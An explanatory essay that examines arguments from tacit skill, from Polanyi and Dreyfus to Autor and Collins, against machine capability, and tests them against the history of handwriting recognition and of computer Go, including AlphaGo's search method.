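# Arguments from tacit skill against machine capability: which failed and which held up

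## What is tacit skill, and what arguments against machines were built on it?

Tacit skill is the ability to do something well without being able to state fully how one does it, such as riding a bicycle or recognising a face. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued from such skills that machines could not read, play certain board games, drive, work with their hands or hold a conversation. Some of the arguments concern what a program can contain, while others concern bodies, societies or equipment, and their conclusions range from "never" to "not for some years yet". Machines now do several of these things, so we can check the arguments against events. People today apply the same reasoning to work where a misjudgement would be dangerous, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems.

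### The cyclist's rule

The standard example of tacit skill comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride a bicycle without being able to tell how he kept his balance. He might have no idea, or a quite wrong one, and still ride without trouble. Yet he must in some sense have known how to coordinate the many small movements involved, because he did it. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote. The more familiar wording, that we know more than we can tell, comes from his 1966 essay.

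Physicists can explain, at least in part, how a rider keeps a bicycle upright. According to *Physics of bicycle riding*, an article from the Swiss Physical Society, a bicycle in a steady turn stays up because the outward force of the turn offsets the pull of the lean. This force grows with the square of the speed. A bicycle that leans at an angle θ and travels at speed v balances on a curve of radius r = v² / (g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rider who leans five degrees at 18 kilometres an hour has to steer a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius shrinks to a quarter, about 7 metres. Children learn to do this without knowing the formula. At very low speeds the outward force is too weak, and a related force, which arises when the rider turns the handlebars abruptly, takes over.

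The phrase "cannot state the rule" refers to the cyclist. Polanyi granted that researchers might find out how people balance on bicycles, and claimed only that people can ride without knowing this. He also thought that such studies would always be incomplete, because a learner who has practised every separate movement must still discover the knack of combining them, which no teacher can explain in words.

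Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on the parts of a performance while attending to the whole. A batsman watches the ball, and if he looks at his bat he misses the stroke. Recognising a face works the same way. The British police of the time put together likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture served only as one clue among others. Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but picked the wrong ones when asked to identify them. Polanyi admitted that such experiments covered only a narrow part of the subject, but they are still decent evidence that people can act on knowledge that they describe incorrectly.

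The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that is knowledge one can put in a sentence, for example that bicycles have two wheels. Knowing how is an ability, which a person can have without being able to describe it, or describe without having it. Ryle denied that knowing how was a form of knowing that. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, then choosing and applying that rule, which people also do well or badly, would require another rule, and so on without end. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, connects this distinction with later philosophers' accounts of bodily skill, including that of Hubert Dreyfus, who based an argument about computers on his account of human skill.

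### Dreyfus against the rule-writers

Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked him to assess its work on artificial intelligence. Expectations in the field were high. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recalls that Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do any human task by 1985. According to Brey, most researchers then believed that intelligence was the manipulation of symbols by fixed formal rules, and that everything people understand could be expressed in rules or definitions that hold in any context. On that view, a programmer's job was to work out the rules of a task and write them down.

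In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) replied that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules. People use cues they are not attending to, as someone looking for a friend in a crowd is dimly aware of all the other faces. They also see what matters in a problem before they start to work on it. Simon and his colleagues had described a program that planned its way through logic problems, but Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had decided what mattered themselves, by sorting its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the programming began. People also make their words only as precise as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressed up close or a mile off, depending on whether the speaker is talking to a child in a crowd or to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

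Dreyfus thought that programmers who tried to add more rules would run into a different problem with each ability. They could never finish listing the facts that might turn out to matter. A program for telling the essential from the inessential would itself need a way to identify what is essential, and so would need another program above it. And since the meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the others, a programmer who had to fix every meaning exactly could not fix any one before fixing the rest. He concluded that language is precise in use but "not strictly rule-like". This is a stronger claim than the one about the cyclist, who cannot state a rule that does exist, because Dreyfus followed the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in doubting that language had a complete set of rules to state.

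Researchers replied that people might follow the rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to saying that a chemical solution solves equations as it settles into equilibrium. A physicist can describe the process with equations, and a computer can work through them step by step, but the solution itself does no calculation. This is a good point, and it also applies to the cyclist, whose path fits the formula for r although he never calculates it.

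The same point can also help the other side. If people get their results without following the rules that describe what they do, a machine might get the same results in some third way. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, argued this in a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He warned against settling questions about machines by introspection, because how our minds seem to us to work does not tell us how a machine must work to reach the same end, or even much about our own brains. Dreyfus had conceded something close to this. He allowed that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information, including the brain, but he set the idea aside because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long.

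### Rules that nobody writes

An engineer can try to make a robot ride a bicycle in two ways. She can study the physics and write a rule for how far to turn the handlebars at each speed and lean. Or she can have the robot learn from examples. To do this, she records good riders' lean, speed and steering many times a second, and a computer gradually adjusts the many settings in a formula until its steering matches theirs. She still writes explicit instructions, but they are for adjusting the settings. She never writes the rule for balancing, and even when the robot can ride, she may be no more able to read that rule from the settings than the cyclist was to tell it to Polanyi.

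A computer only follows explicit instructions, but this does not mean that somebody must have stated the rules of every skill it has. Much of the argument about tacit skill depends on treating these two claims as the same.

The idea of machines that learn already existed when Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, described two rival schools. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic. The other took learning as its model, used statistics, and tried to simulate how nerve cells interact. In 1965 Hubert had argued mainly against the first school, which then led the field.

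### Autor's paradox and Collins's three kinds

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, brought the idea into economics. In a 2014 paper, he used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating work when people know more than they can tell. Employers can hand a task to a computer when somebody can write out the steps, as with much clerical work. They have more trouble automating tasks that call for judgement or common sense, and physical work in changing surroundings. Autor used this to help explain why middle-paid jobs were disappearing while jobs that need long education and low-paid service jobs were not.

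His colleague Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, first prepared for a 2019 conference, thought the conclusion premature, but his visits to factories support the starting point. As a young researcher he had planned to collect the blueprints that plants used to install new equipment, but he found the process much more improvised. The engineers who had designed a machine, or the people who had sold it, got it running on the shop floor with the plant's craftsmen, then gradually left it to workers with less schooling. Those workers came to understand the machine differently from its designers, had great trouble saying what they did, and often altered the machine. In such cases nobody, including the people who built the equipment, has a full written account of the skill.

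Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by why they go unsaid, a question Polanyi and Autor said little about. Relational tacit knowledge is what people leave unsaid for practical reasons. An apprentice picks it up by working beside an expert, but someone could spell it out with enough questioning. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is skill held by a society, and individuals have it only by taking part in that society's life. Collins's example, which Lowney quotes, is a martial artist who could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat. This is physically possible, but it is wrong because of what a community counts as a fight.

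Collins thought that machines could in principle acquire both relational and somatic tacit knowledge. He saw the body as a sort of machine, and he argued that a robot that rode a bicycle would make the skill explicit, because engineers could take the robot apart and state how its parts produce the result. He thought that only people could have collective tacit knowledge, at least for the time being, and he counted driving through traffic to a destination as an example. In 2018 he said he would change his mind if a machine showed general common sense by passing a very demanding Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

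Lowney objects that a machine can succeed without making anything explicit. In a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, the intermediate steps can be too complex for the programmers to describe. The objection seems right. Collins had tied whether a machine can do something to whether anybody can say how, but the objection separates these questions, and only the first matters for what machines are capable of.

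### Six arguments

Writers who start from tacit skill reach conclusions about machines by roughly six routes, and many of them use several at once.

The simplest argument, the unstated-rules argument, is that nobody can program the skill because nobody can state its rules, and a program can contain only rules that somebody wrote. The claim that nobody can state the rules is often exaggerated, as the physics of the bicycle shows. The assumption about programs is more doubtful, because a program that learns from examples can end up with a rule no one wrote. Dreyfus described a small example, a pattern-recognition program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and tested its own features. He admitted that it showed the difficulty to be partly soluble, but discounted it, in part because it had recognised only five letters. That was a fair criticism of one program in 1965, but it gave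 no reason to think a larger one would fail.

The judgement argument holds that machines cannot match people at tasks with too many possibilities to calculate. If a task offers thirty choices at every step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences. People cope because they sense intuitively which few are worth considering, whereas a machine, according to the argument, has no such sense and can only calculate. Dreyfus made the case from chess, where programmers' rules of thumb either threw out good moves or left too many to examine. The questionable claim is that a machine that calculates can have no substitute for intuition. A program could calculate a single number for how promising a situation looks and use it to decide where to search. People's intuition may feel nothing like a number, but that doesn't prevent a machine from using one. Whether anyone could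 find a way to produce good numbers was an open empirical question in 1965.

According to the body argument, a skill grows out of having a living body that senses, acts and has needs, so a computer, which has no such body, cannot have the skill. In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus mentions this argument only in a footnote, where he credits it to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and says that he will not defend it there. By 1967 he was defending it. Papert reports that he claimed, among other things, that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for table tennis. Papert answered that whether a given arm can reach a ball in time is a routine engineering problem on which existential philosophy has no bearing. He had found the doubtful step in the argument, because although people may well acquire a skill through their bodies, it does not follow that the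 skill needs a living body, or that sensors, motors or recordings of human movement could not supply what the body contributes.

The society argument has the same structure as the argument from the body, but it rests on upbringing. It holds that using a skill properly requires sharing a community's purposes and its sense of what is fitting. People acquire these by growing up in the community and taking part in it, and a machine does neither, so it will lack the skill. Dreyfus illustrated this with an example from Wittgenstein. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown" to a child who has no language yet, the child cannot know whether the word means the colour, the shape, the size or the table itself. The child has to share in some activity with the teacher before it can tell which is meant. Dreyfus used the example to answer an obvious objection to his argument about rules. The logician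 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had suggested that translation programs might succeed if they could learn, and Dreyfus answered that learning a language already presupposes human abilities that programs lack. The least secure premise in the society argument is that taking part is the only way to acquire a community's purposes and sense of what is fitting. People leave behind an enormous record of what they say to one another and in what circumstances, and it is not obvious in advance how much of a society's unspoken knowledge one can recover from it.

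The more modest data-and-hardware argument is that machines cannot do a skilled job because they lack recorded practice to learn from, or sensors or moving parts of the necessary quality. This can be true in a given year, but it doesn't follow that the lack will last. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Data on tacit skill is especially scarce because experts cannot write down what they cannot say, but it is sometimes possible to record what one cannot describe. Polanyi told the story of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist and spy, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold but recognised him in a film of him walking about, which preserved clues that Fuchs could not have listed.

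The rare-case argument is by far the oldest. Dreyfus traced it to René Descartes, who held that a machine might do many things as well as people or better but would still fail at others, because it needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, while reason serves in every situation. The argument is that possible situations are endless, and a machine can be ready only for those its makers or its examples covered. People handle the rest by common sense, so the machine will sometimes fail where a person would not. Dreyfus's own example was betting on horses. A program could use age, jockey and past form, and might even beat the average handicapper, but it could not allow for a horse with an allergy to goldenrod or a jockey who had just quarrelled with the owner.

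The argument's premise about people needs examining, since people also miss allergic horses. Papert found the talk of humans' "infinite" capacities too vague to assess, and remarked that humans have limits as well. Even if all the premises are granted, the argument shows only that the machine will do worse than people in some situations. It could still do better overall, and whether that is good enough depends on how often the rare cases come up and how bad the failures are.

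### Never, not by existing methods, not soon

Any of these arguments can end in one of three claims. The strongest is that no method will ever let machines do the task. The two weaker claims are that machines cannot do it by existing methods and that they will not do it soon. The strongest claim implies both weaker ones, but neither of those implies the other. If existing methods fail, a new one may still arrive next year. If machines will not do the task soon, the reason may be only that an existing method needs a computer that nobody will be able to afford for two decades.

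A single machine that performs a skill refutes the claim that machines "never" will. It doesn't refute "not by existing methods" if its makers had to invent a new one, and it counts against "not soon" only if the person who made the claim gave some idea of a date. If the arguments from the body and society work, they suggest "never" for a machine without a living body or an upbringing. A shortage of data or equipment supports little more than "not soon".

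Writers on the subject have not kept these claims separate, and Dreyfus combined all of them in one sentence near the end of his paper. He wrote that current difficulties suggest that "the areas of intelligent activity are discontinuous and that the boundary is near". The difficulties were those of particular programs, written with the methods of the day. From them he inferred a discontinuity, a difference in kind that no amount of improvement would ever carry a digital computer across. He also inferred that the field had little further to go before it stopped. A reader who accepts the evidence of current difficulties, which was good evidence in 1965, may not notice that the sentence also uses it to support these two further claims.

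The strength of the claim varies elsewhere in the paper. In his summary, Dreyfus says that real progress in the harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", which rules out only existing machines. Twenty pages before the sentence about the boundary, he writes only that the boundary "may be near", and that experiment alone can show how far faster machines and cleverer programs will push it back. On the next page he sets out to show that a boundary exists, "near or far off".

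Papert recognized early that Dreyfus was making three separate claims: that machines have some limit in principle, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. He pointed out that a limit has no bearing on research until someone says where it is. His more serious charge was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that a problem had no solution. This is a little unfair, because Dreyfus explicitly says he can fix no limit to how closely clever programming might approximate human results. But the charge is accurate for the passages where he leaves out this qualification.

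Retelling can also change the strength of a claim. Autor wrote of Polanyi's paradox that people cannot "currently" computerise many familiar tasks, because they do not know the rules. About five years later, Piore summarised him as arguing that machines would "never" be a complete substitute for the human capacity to form tacit knowledge.

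## Could machines learn to read handwriting?

Almost any adult can read the letter "a" in a stranger's handwriting without being able to say what all the a's have in common. This makes handwriting a good example for the unstated-rules argument, and sceptics used it for nearly forty years. In 2003, three economists chose it as a task that programmers could not capture in rules, but American banks had already been using machines to read the amounts on cheques for several years.

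### The claims

By 1965, researchers had already missed their own deadlines for machines that could read print, let alone handwriting. Dreyfus collected the forecasts. In 1957 Erwin Reifler, who worked on machine translation, promised that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported estimates of another five years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected that, for the foreseeable future, reading machines would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

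Dreyfus thought programs had trouble with handwriting because they did not recognise letters as people do. Programs of the time either straightened and resized a letter to compare it with stored templates, or checked it against a list of traits. He argued that people do neither and instead recognise a letter even while seeing that it is crooked or broken. He added that a list of traits becomes unmanageable as the number of patterns grows, and that some categories may have no such list. For this last point he drew on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Relatives look alike in overlapping ways, but no single feature is common to the whole family, and a new cousin can always turn up who matches none of the listed features exactly. Dreyfus thought digital computers could handle reading a typed page, but he classed the recognition of "varied and distorted patterns" as "totally intractable",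 which for digital computers amounts to "never".

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a related argument about the design of letters in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982). The computer scientist Donald Knuth had proposed describing typefaces by the settings of many parameters, and Hofstadter replied that no such set could capture the essence of a category. The letter x illustrates the difficulty. Most Americans think of it as two crossing slashes, but McGraw and Hofstadter pointed out in *Letter Spirit* (1993) that English children learn to write it as two small crescents that touch back to back. The two groups can therefore see different parts in the same written letter.

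According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Hofstadter argued in 1985 that recognising characters in all the ways people do contains most, if not all, of the fundamental challenges of artificial intelligence. The problem could be that hard and still be solvable by machines, and Hofstadter was himself trying to build programs that designed alphabets.

The economists' version of the argument is the most cautious. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples of nonroutine tasks were driving through city traffic and "deciphering the scrawled handwriting on a personal check". They wrote that such tasks require abilities that "cannot at present be described in terms of a set of programmable rules", which leaves open whether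 they could be later. In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks as software under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

All of these are mainly unstated-rules arguments, although Dreyfus's worry about ever-longer lists also resembles the judgement argument. Their shared premise has held up well, since nobody had written down satisfactory rules for reading handwriting in 1965 or 2003, and nobody has since.

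### How a program learns to tell a 7 from a 1

To learn from examples, a program needs many images that people have labelled with the right answers. It treats each image as a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel, and combines these with its adjustable settings to calculate a score for each possible answer. It then measures how far the scores are from the right ones, changes each setting a little in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next image.

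Suppose each image has only four pixels, two by two, and each pixel is 1 for ink or 0 for blank paper. A handwritten "1" fills the two right-hand pixels, and a "7" fills those and the top-left pixel. The program has one setting for each pixel, and all the settings start at zero. Its score for an image is the sum of the settings for the inked pixels. The score should be 1 for a "7" and 0 for a "1".

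The first image is a 7. It scores 0 when it should score 1, so the program raises the settings of its three inked pixels by a fifth of the error, to 0.2. The same image would now score 0.6. The next image is a 1. Its two inked pixels each have a setting of 0.2, so it scores 0.4 when it should score 0. The program lowers both settings by a fifth of 0.4, to 0.12, and leaves the top-left setting at 0.2. After ten rounds of this, the top-left setting is about 0.73 and the two on the right are about 0.06. A 7 now scores about 0.85 and a 1 about 0.12. A programmer wrote the rule for correcting the settings, but nobody specified that the top-left corner distinguishes these two digits.

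Real digits are messy, and many careless 1s have ink in the top-left corner, so a neural network has several layers of settings between the pixels and the scores. Early layers pick out small features, like edges and the ends of strokes, and later layers combine them. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how much each setting in every layer contributed to it. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, applies the same small group of settings to every part of the picture, so it can still detect a stroke that the writer has put slightly to one side.

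Dreyfus quoted the pattern-recognition researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser as saying that no program at the time could generate its own features to test for. They could "barely guess" how anyone might overcome this. Uhr and Vossler's program for five letters had made a small start at generating features, and convolutional networks did so on a much larger scale, learning their features during training.

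### The cheque reader

Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T reported the best-known early results in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). They trained a convolutional network with about 60,000 adjustable settings on 60,000 images of digits handwritten by census employees and high-school students. The network misread 0.95 per cent of 10,000 new digits, or 0.8 per cent after the researchers added artificially distorted copies to the training images. A program with a single layer of settings, like the one in the example above, misread 12 per cent. Dreyfus had given people's tolerance of skewed and deformed shapes as a reason why machines would struggle, but training on such shapes made the network more accurate.

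This was an ordinary digital computer recognising varied and distorted patterns, which refutes the claim that one never could, at least for digits. It doesn't refute Hofstadter, who was asking for much more. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* stresses that people can learn a new character from very few examples, break it into strokes, draw it afresh and make up others in the same style. A digit reader that needs thousands of examples of each digit can only recognise new ones. That is still enough for a bank, which only needs to know how much money to move.

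Cheques are harder than loose digits, because the machine has to find the amount on the cheque and decide where one digit ends and the next begins. LeCun's system tried many ways of cutting up the amount, scored the pieces and chose the reading with the best total. When the result was too doubtful, it rejected the cheque and left it to a person. The team thought banks would find such a system worthwhile if it read half the cheques correctly, rejected 49 per cent and misread 1 per cent. On 646 business cheques it read 82 per cent correctly, rejected 17 per cent and misread 1 per cent. But the amounts on those cheques were machine-printed, so the result is weak evidence about handwriting. The system's commercial use is better evidence. NCR, which makes equipment for banks, put it into service in 1996, and by 1998 it was reading several million cheques a day.

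### What one bank's software could read

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane had seen cheque-reading software at work in a large American bank, which they called Cabot Bank in *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002). Its staff processed 2.8 million cheques a day. In 1994 the bank began photographing its cheques and using software to read the printed and handwritten amounts. By 1999 the software was reading about 57 per cent of the amounts. The rest went to a fast typist, who looked at the figures. If she was unsure, she passed the image to a slower colleague, who compared the figures with the amount written in words. People also still checked signatures, removed staples and found out why some deposits did not add up.

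The 57 per cent figure covers print and handwriting together, so it does not measure how well the software read handwriting alone. It also depended on how the bank adjusted the software, which misread some amounts and rejected others that it had read correctly. Misread amounts were expensive to put right, and the bank chose settings that kept the total cost down. The computer took amounts in clear print or clear handwriting, and people took the poor handwriting. Those who read it well were paid more for their skill. The best typists earned $13.50 an hour with bonuses, while the workers who removed staples earned $9.51.

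Reading "scrawled" handwriting was therefore a fair example, in 2003, of work that people still did. But Autor and colleagues' explanation was flawed. They described reading legible amounts as a "rules-based task" and reading badly formed ones as a task that nobody could reduce to rules, but nobody could state the rules for reading neat handwriting either. If the bank's software resembled LeCun's, it had learned to read neat writing from examples, and better training could extend it to messier writing without anyone stating a rule. The economists did expect the software to improve, and the bank already needed fewer typists per million cheques.

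The amount on a cheque is also easy for a machine to read because it is in a known place and consists of digits. In their 2003 paper, Autor and colleagues noted, following Herbert Simon, that engineers can often automate a task that seems to need flexibility if they control the surroundings well enough, which they can't do with an old letter.

### From amounts to manuscripts

In joined-up writing, a program cannot easily detect where one letter ends and the next begins. The same person's letters also change shape from word to word. *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014) describes methods that researchers had to retrain, or even reprogram, for each new style of writing. Abbreviations, damage and unfamiliar spelling make historical manuscripts harder still to read. As recently as early 2025, according to *Gemini as Transcriber?*, the US National Archives had told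 volunteers that "reading cursive is a superpower" and recruited thousands of them to type up old documents.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model that accepts images, in November 2025. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, a historian reports testing it with Lianne Leddy on 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including letters, minutes and legal papers. They ran the whole set ten times. The usual measure, the character error rate, is the number of single-character corrections needed to make a transcript match the reference text, divided by the length of that text. Gemini's rate was 1.67 per cent, and it got 4.42 per cent of words wrong. Excluding errors in punctuation and capitals, and on ambiguous or illegible text, the rates were 0.69 and 1.33 per cent. Transkribus, a specialised system that many archives use,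 gets about 8 per cent of characters wrong on English documents without extra training, and about 3 per cent after users supply dozens of sample pages.

The historian concludes that Gemini matches the best humans at reading handwriting. This is probably too strong, because he did not have expert transcribers read the same pages. He relies on a 1980s study of people copying typed text, in which experienced typists got 0.95 per cent of characters wrong and novices 3.2 per cent. As he notes, people would do worse with handwriting. But most of the typists' errors were slips of the finger, so their error rates are a poor measure of how well people read.

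*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) directly compared an earlier Gemini model with student research assistants on printed German patents from 1877 to 1918. The model's text was closer than the assistants' to a corrected version for 27 of the 41 files. Reference texts also have faults. *CHURRO* (2025), a paper on a model for reading historical documents, examined 50 examples and found two in which the reference text left out part of the page.

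Dreyfus described patients with brain injuries who could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides, and he thought digital computers were confined to this kind of slow, explicit classification. Gemini runs on digital computers, but it read handwriting best when testers kept its step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, with scores up to 75 per cent better than at higher settings.

Results are worse for older documents and for languages other than English. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) cites a multilingual comparison in which neither language models nor Transkribus was consistently better. Commercial models did best in English, and the review attributes their weaker results in other languages to their training data. This supports an argument from limited data and hardware, but only for the claim that machines can't yet read such documents well.

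Medieval handwriting is harder still. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on English court records, that got 21 per cent of words wrong. Adding simple statistics on which words tend to follow one another cut this to 18 per cent, and having Gemini 3 Pro correct the transcripts cut it to 12 per cent, though in one case the correction made the transcript worse. *When Simpler Is Better* (2026) found that large general models often failed on the shorthand scribes used in medieval Latin. A smaller model with specialised training did much better, but still got 14.6 per cent of characters wrong. The paper lists general models such as DeepSeek-OCR and Mistral-OCR-3 but not Gemini 3, so it doesn't show how well the strongest general models would do.

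Whether such error rates are good enough depends on the task. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of Greek papyri, found that one scholarly task still worked with 20 per cent of characters wrong, while another needed an error rate of no more than 3 per cent.

### Mistakes that look right

Language models produce likely text, so their misreadings tend to be plausible and hard to spot. In the Gemini test of English documents, 61 per cent of the errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable, usually by tidying the spelling, punctuation or capitals. Another 6 per cent were wrong names or numbers. If a clerk wrote 1766 and the model produces 1765, nothing in the transcript looks wrong. The testers found no invented passages in any of the ten runs, although one reader replied that in his own work Gemini sometimes skipped lines and substituted words.

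Other researchers did find models inventing text. *CHURRO* describes a model that could not read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter and instead wrote, in Dutch, "This is a letter." *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3, when reading printed Chinese newspapers from the 1940s, sometimes lost track of an article and made up a historically plausible story.

The rare-case argument has some support, because a model can be very accurate on ordinary pages and still fail on an unusual one, and the failure may be hard to notice. People also guess from context, but a careful transcriber marks a word as illegible when she cannot read it. LeCun's cheque reader similarly rejected amounts when its scores were too uncertain. A historian who uses a language model has to compare the names and dates with the original image, even when the transcript reads well.

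## Did Go need an intuition that machines could not have?

Before Go became the standard example of a game that needs intuition, people made the same argument about chess. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the one Simon helped to write. He thought that good players first zero in on a promising part of the board, as when someone simply notices that an enemy rook has no defender. They then count out the possible moves and replies, which was all that programs could do.

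In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The loss refuted less of his argument than it seemed to, because he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had granted that a computer could in principle calculate the whole of a finite game like chess. But he had also put chess and Go among the problems that digital computers could handle to "only a small extent", and he was wrong about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Its speed, with some chess knowledge, made up for its lack of intuition. Go players did not expect this approach to work for their game.

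### What people said about Go

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more territory at the end wins.

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *The Mystery of Go*, called the principles of good play "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". An experienced player often cannot explain convincingly to a beginner why one move is better than another. The player may say only that a move looks influential, or that the alternative is too timid or too close to the enemy. Good concluded that Go would be harder to program than chess. Programmers could either express these judgements in precise quantities or design a program that learns. They had made hardly any progress on the first.

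Thirty-two years later, The New York Times, in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), reported the opinion of Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. Hut thought it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat the best humans. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". In 2014 Rémi Coulom, another leading programmer, guessed that a machine would beat a top player without a handicap in perhaps ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions.

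Good compared the difficulty of two games, Fotland ruled out one method, and Hut and Coulom gave rough dates, so their claims are unusually easy to check. None of the four said that machines would never play Go well.

### Counting positions and judging them

The judgement argument about Go combines two difficulties, one of which is the number of positions. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from and a Go player about 200, so four moves can lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Faster computers help little because each further move multiplies the work by 200. A machine a thousand times faster could look only 1.3 moves further ahead. The New York Times calculated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead in Go, even if it discarded most of the possibilities.

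The other difficulty is judging the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen 9, and adjusting for their placement. In Go all stones are alike, and counting territory is misleading, because a single stone can let the opponent capture the stones that enclose a large area. Experts look at a group of stones and sense whether it is "alive", meaning that the opponent cannot capture it, or "dead".

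A player who could judge every position perfectly would need to look only one move ahead, and an infinitely fast computer could play out every line to the end without judging positions at all. Go programmers had neither perfect judgement nor unlimited computing speed. Fotland gave his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic notions, such as attacking weak groups. These cut the number of moves it considered from 200 to between five and ten, but he found it very hard to write down what makes a position good.

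In 2006 Coulom introduced a partial solution, a method in which the program plays a position out to the end many times, with largely random moves, and counts the wins. If Black wins 600 of 1,000 games, the position scores 0.6 for Black. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, hoped that randomness would let machines master the game. Programs improved, but only to the level of strong amateurs.

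### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo, a program by Google's research company DeepMind, had a separate neural network for each difficulty, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The policy network proposes moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing games against itself (self-play). The value network estimates who is winning and expresses this as a single number. DeepMind trained it to predict the winners of games that the policy network had played against itself.

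A tree search combines the two. It consists of many trial runs, each of which starts from the current position and follows a line of moves. At every step the program takes the move with the highest total of

Q + U, where U = c × P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the trials that have gone through that move. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the program explores. When a trial reaches a new position, the program evaluates the position and includes the result in the Q of every move that led there. In 2016, AlphaGo evaluated positions by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout.

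Suppose the program is choosing between two moves, and c is 2. It has tried move A nine times, with an average estimated chance of winning of 0.50, and the policy network gave A a probability of 0.6. It has tried move B once, with a result of 0.45, and B's probability is 0.2. A's total is 0.50 + 2 × 0.6/10 = 0.62, and B's is 0.45 + 2 × 0.2/2 = 0.65. The program tries B again, although A has the better average, because it has tried B only once. If the new trial gives 0.25, B's average drops to 0.35 and its total to about 0.48, so the search goes back to A. If the trial gives 0.75, B's total rises to about 0.73 and the search stays with B. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

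The policy network limits the search to a few plausible moves out of 200, and with the value network, the search doesn't have to follow each one to the end of the game. The value network also avoids a circularity that Dreyfus had found in chess as well as in language. Programmers scored a position by separate measures, such as how much danger each piece was in, but danger depends on who has the initiative, which in turn depends on which pieces are in danger. The value network evaluates the whole board and produces one number, so programmers don't have to define danger.

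### The matches, and a program without human teachers

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before, and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought this was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. According to *Computer Go*, Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the last. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

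Hut had predicted that Go would take machines a hundred years, but it took nineteen. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he told the reporter who had interviewed him in 1997, in an article carried by the Deccan Herald. Coulom had predicted ten years, and it took about two. Fotland was right that brute force would not work. Good was right that Go would be harder than chess and that a learning program was one way to get a machine to play it well.

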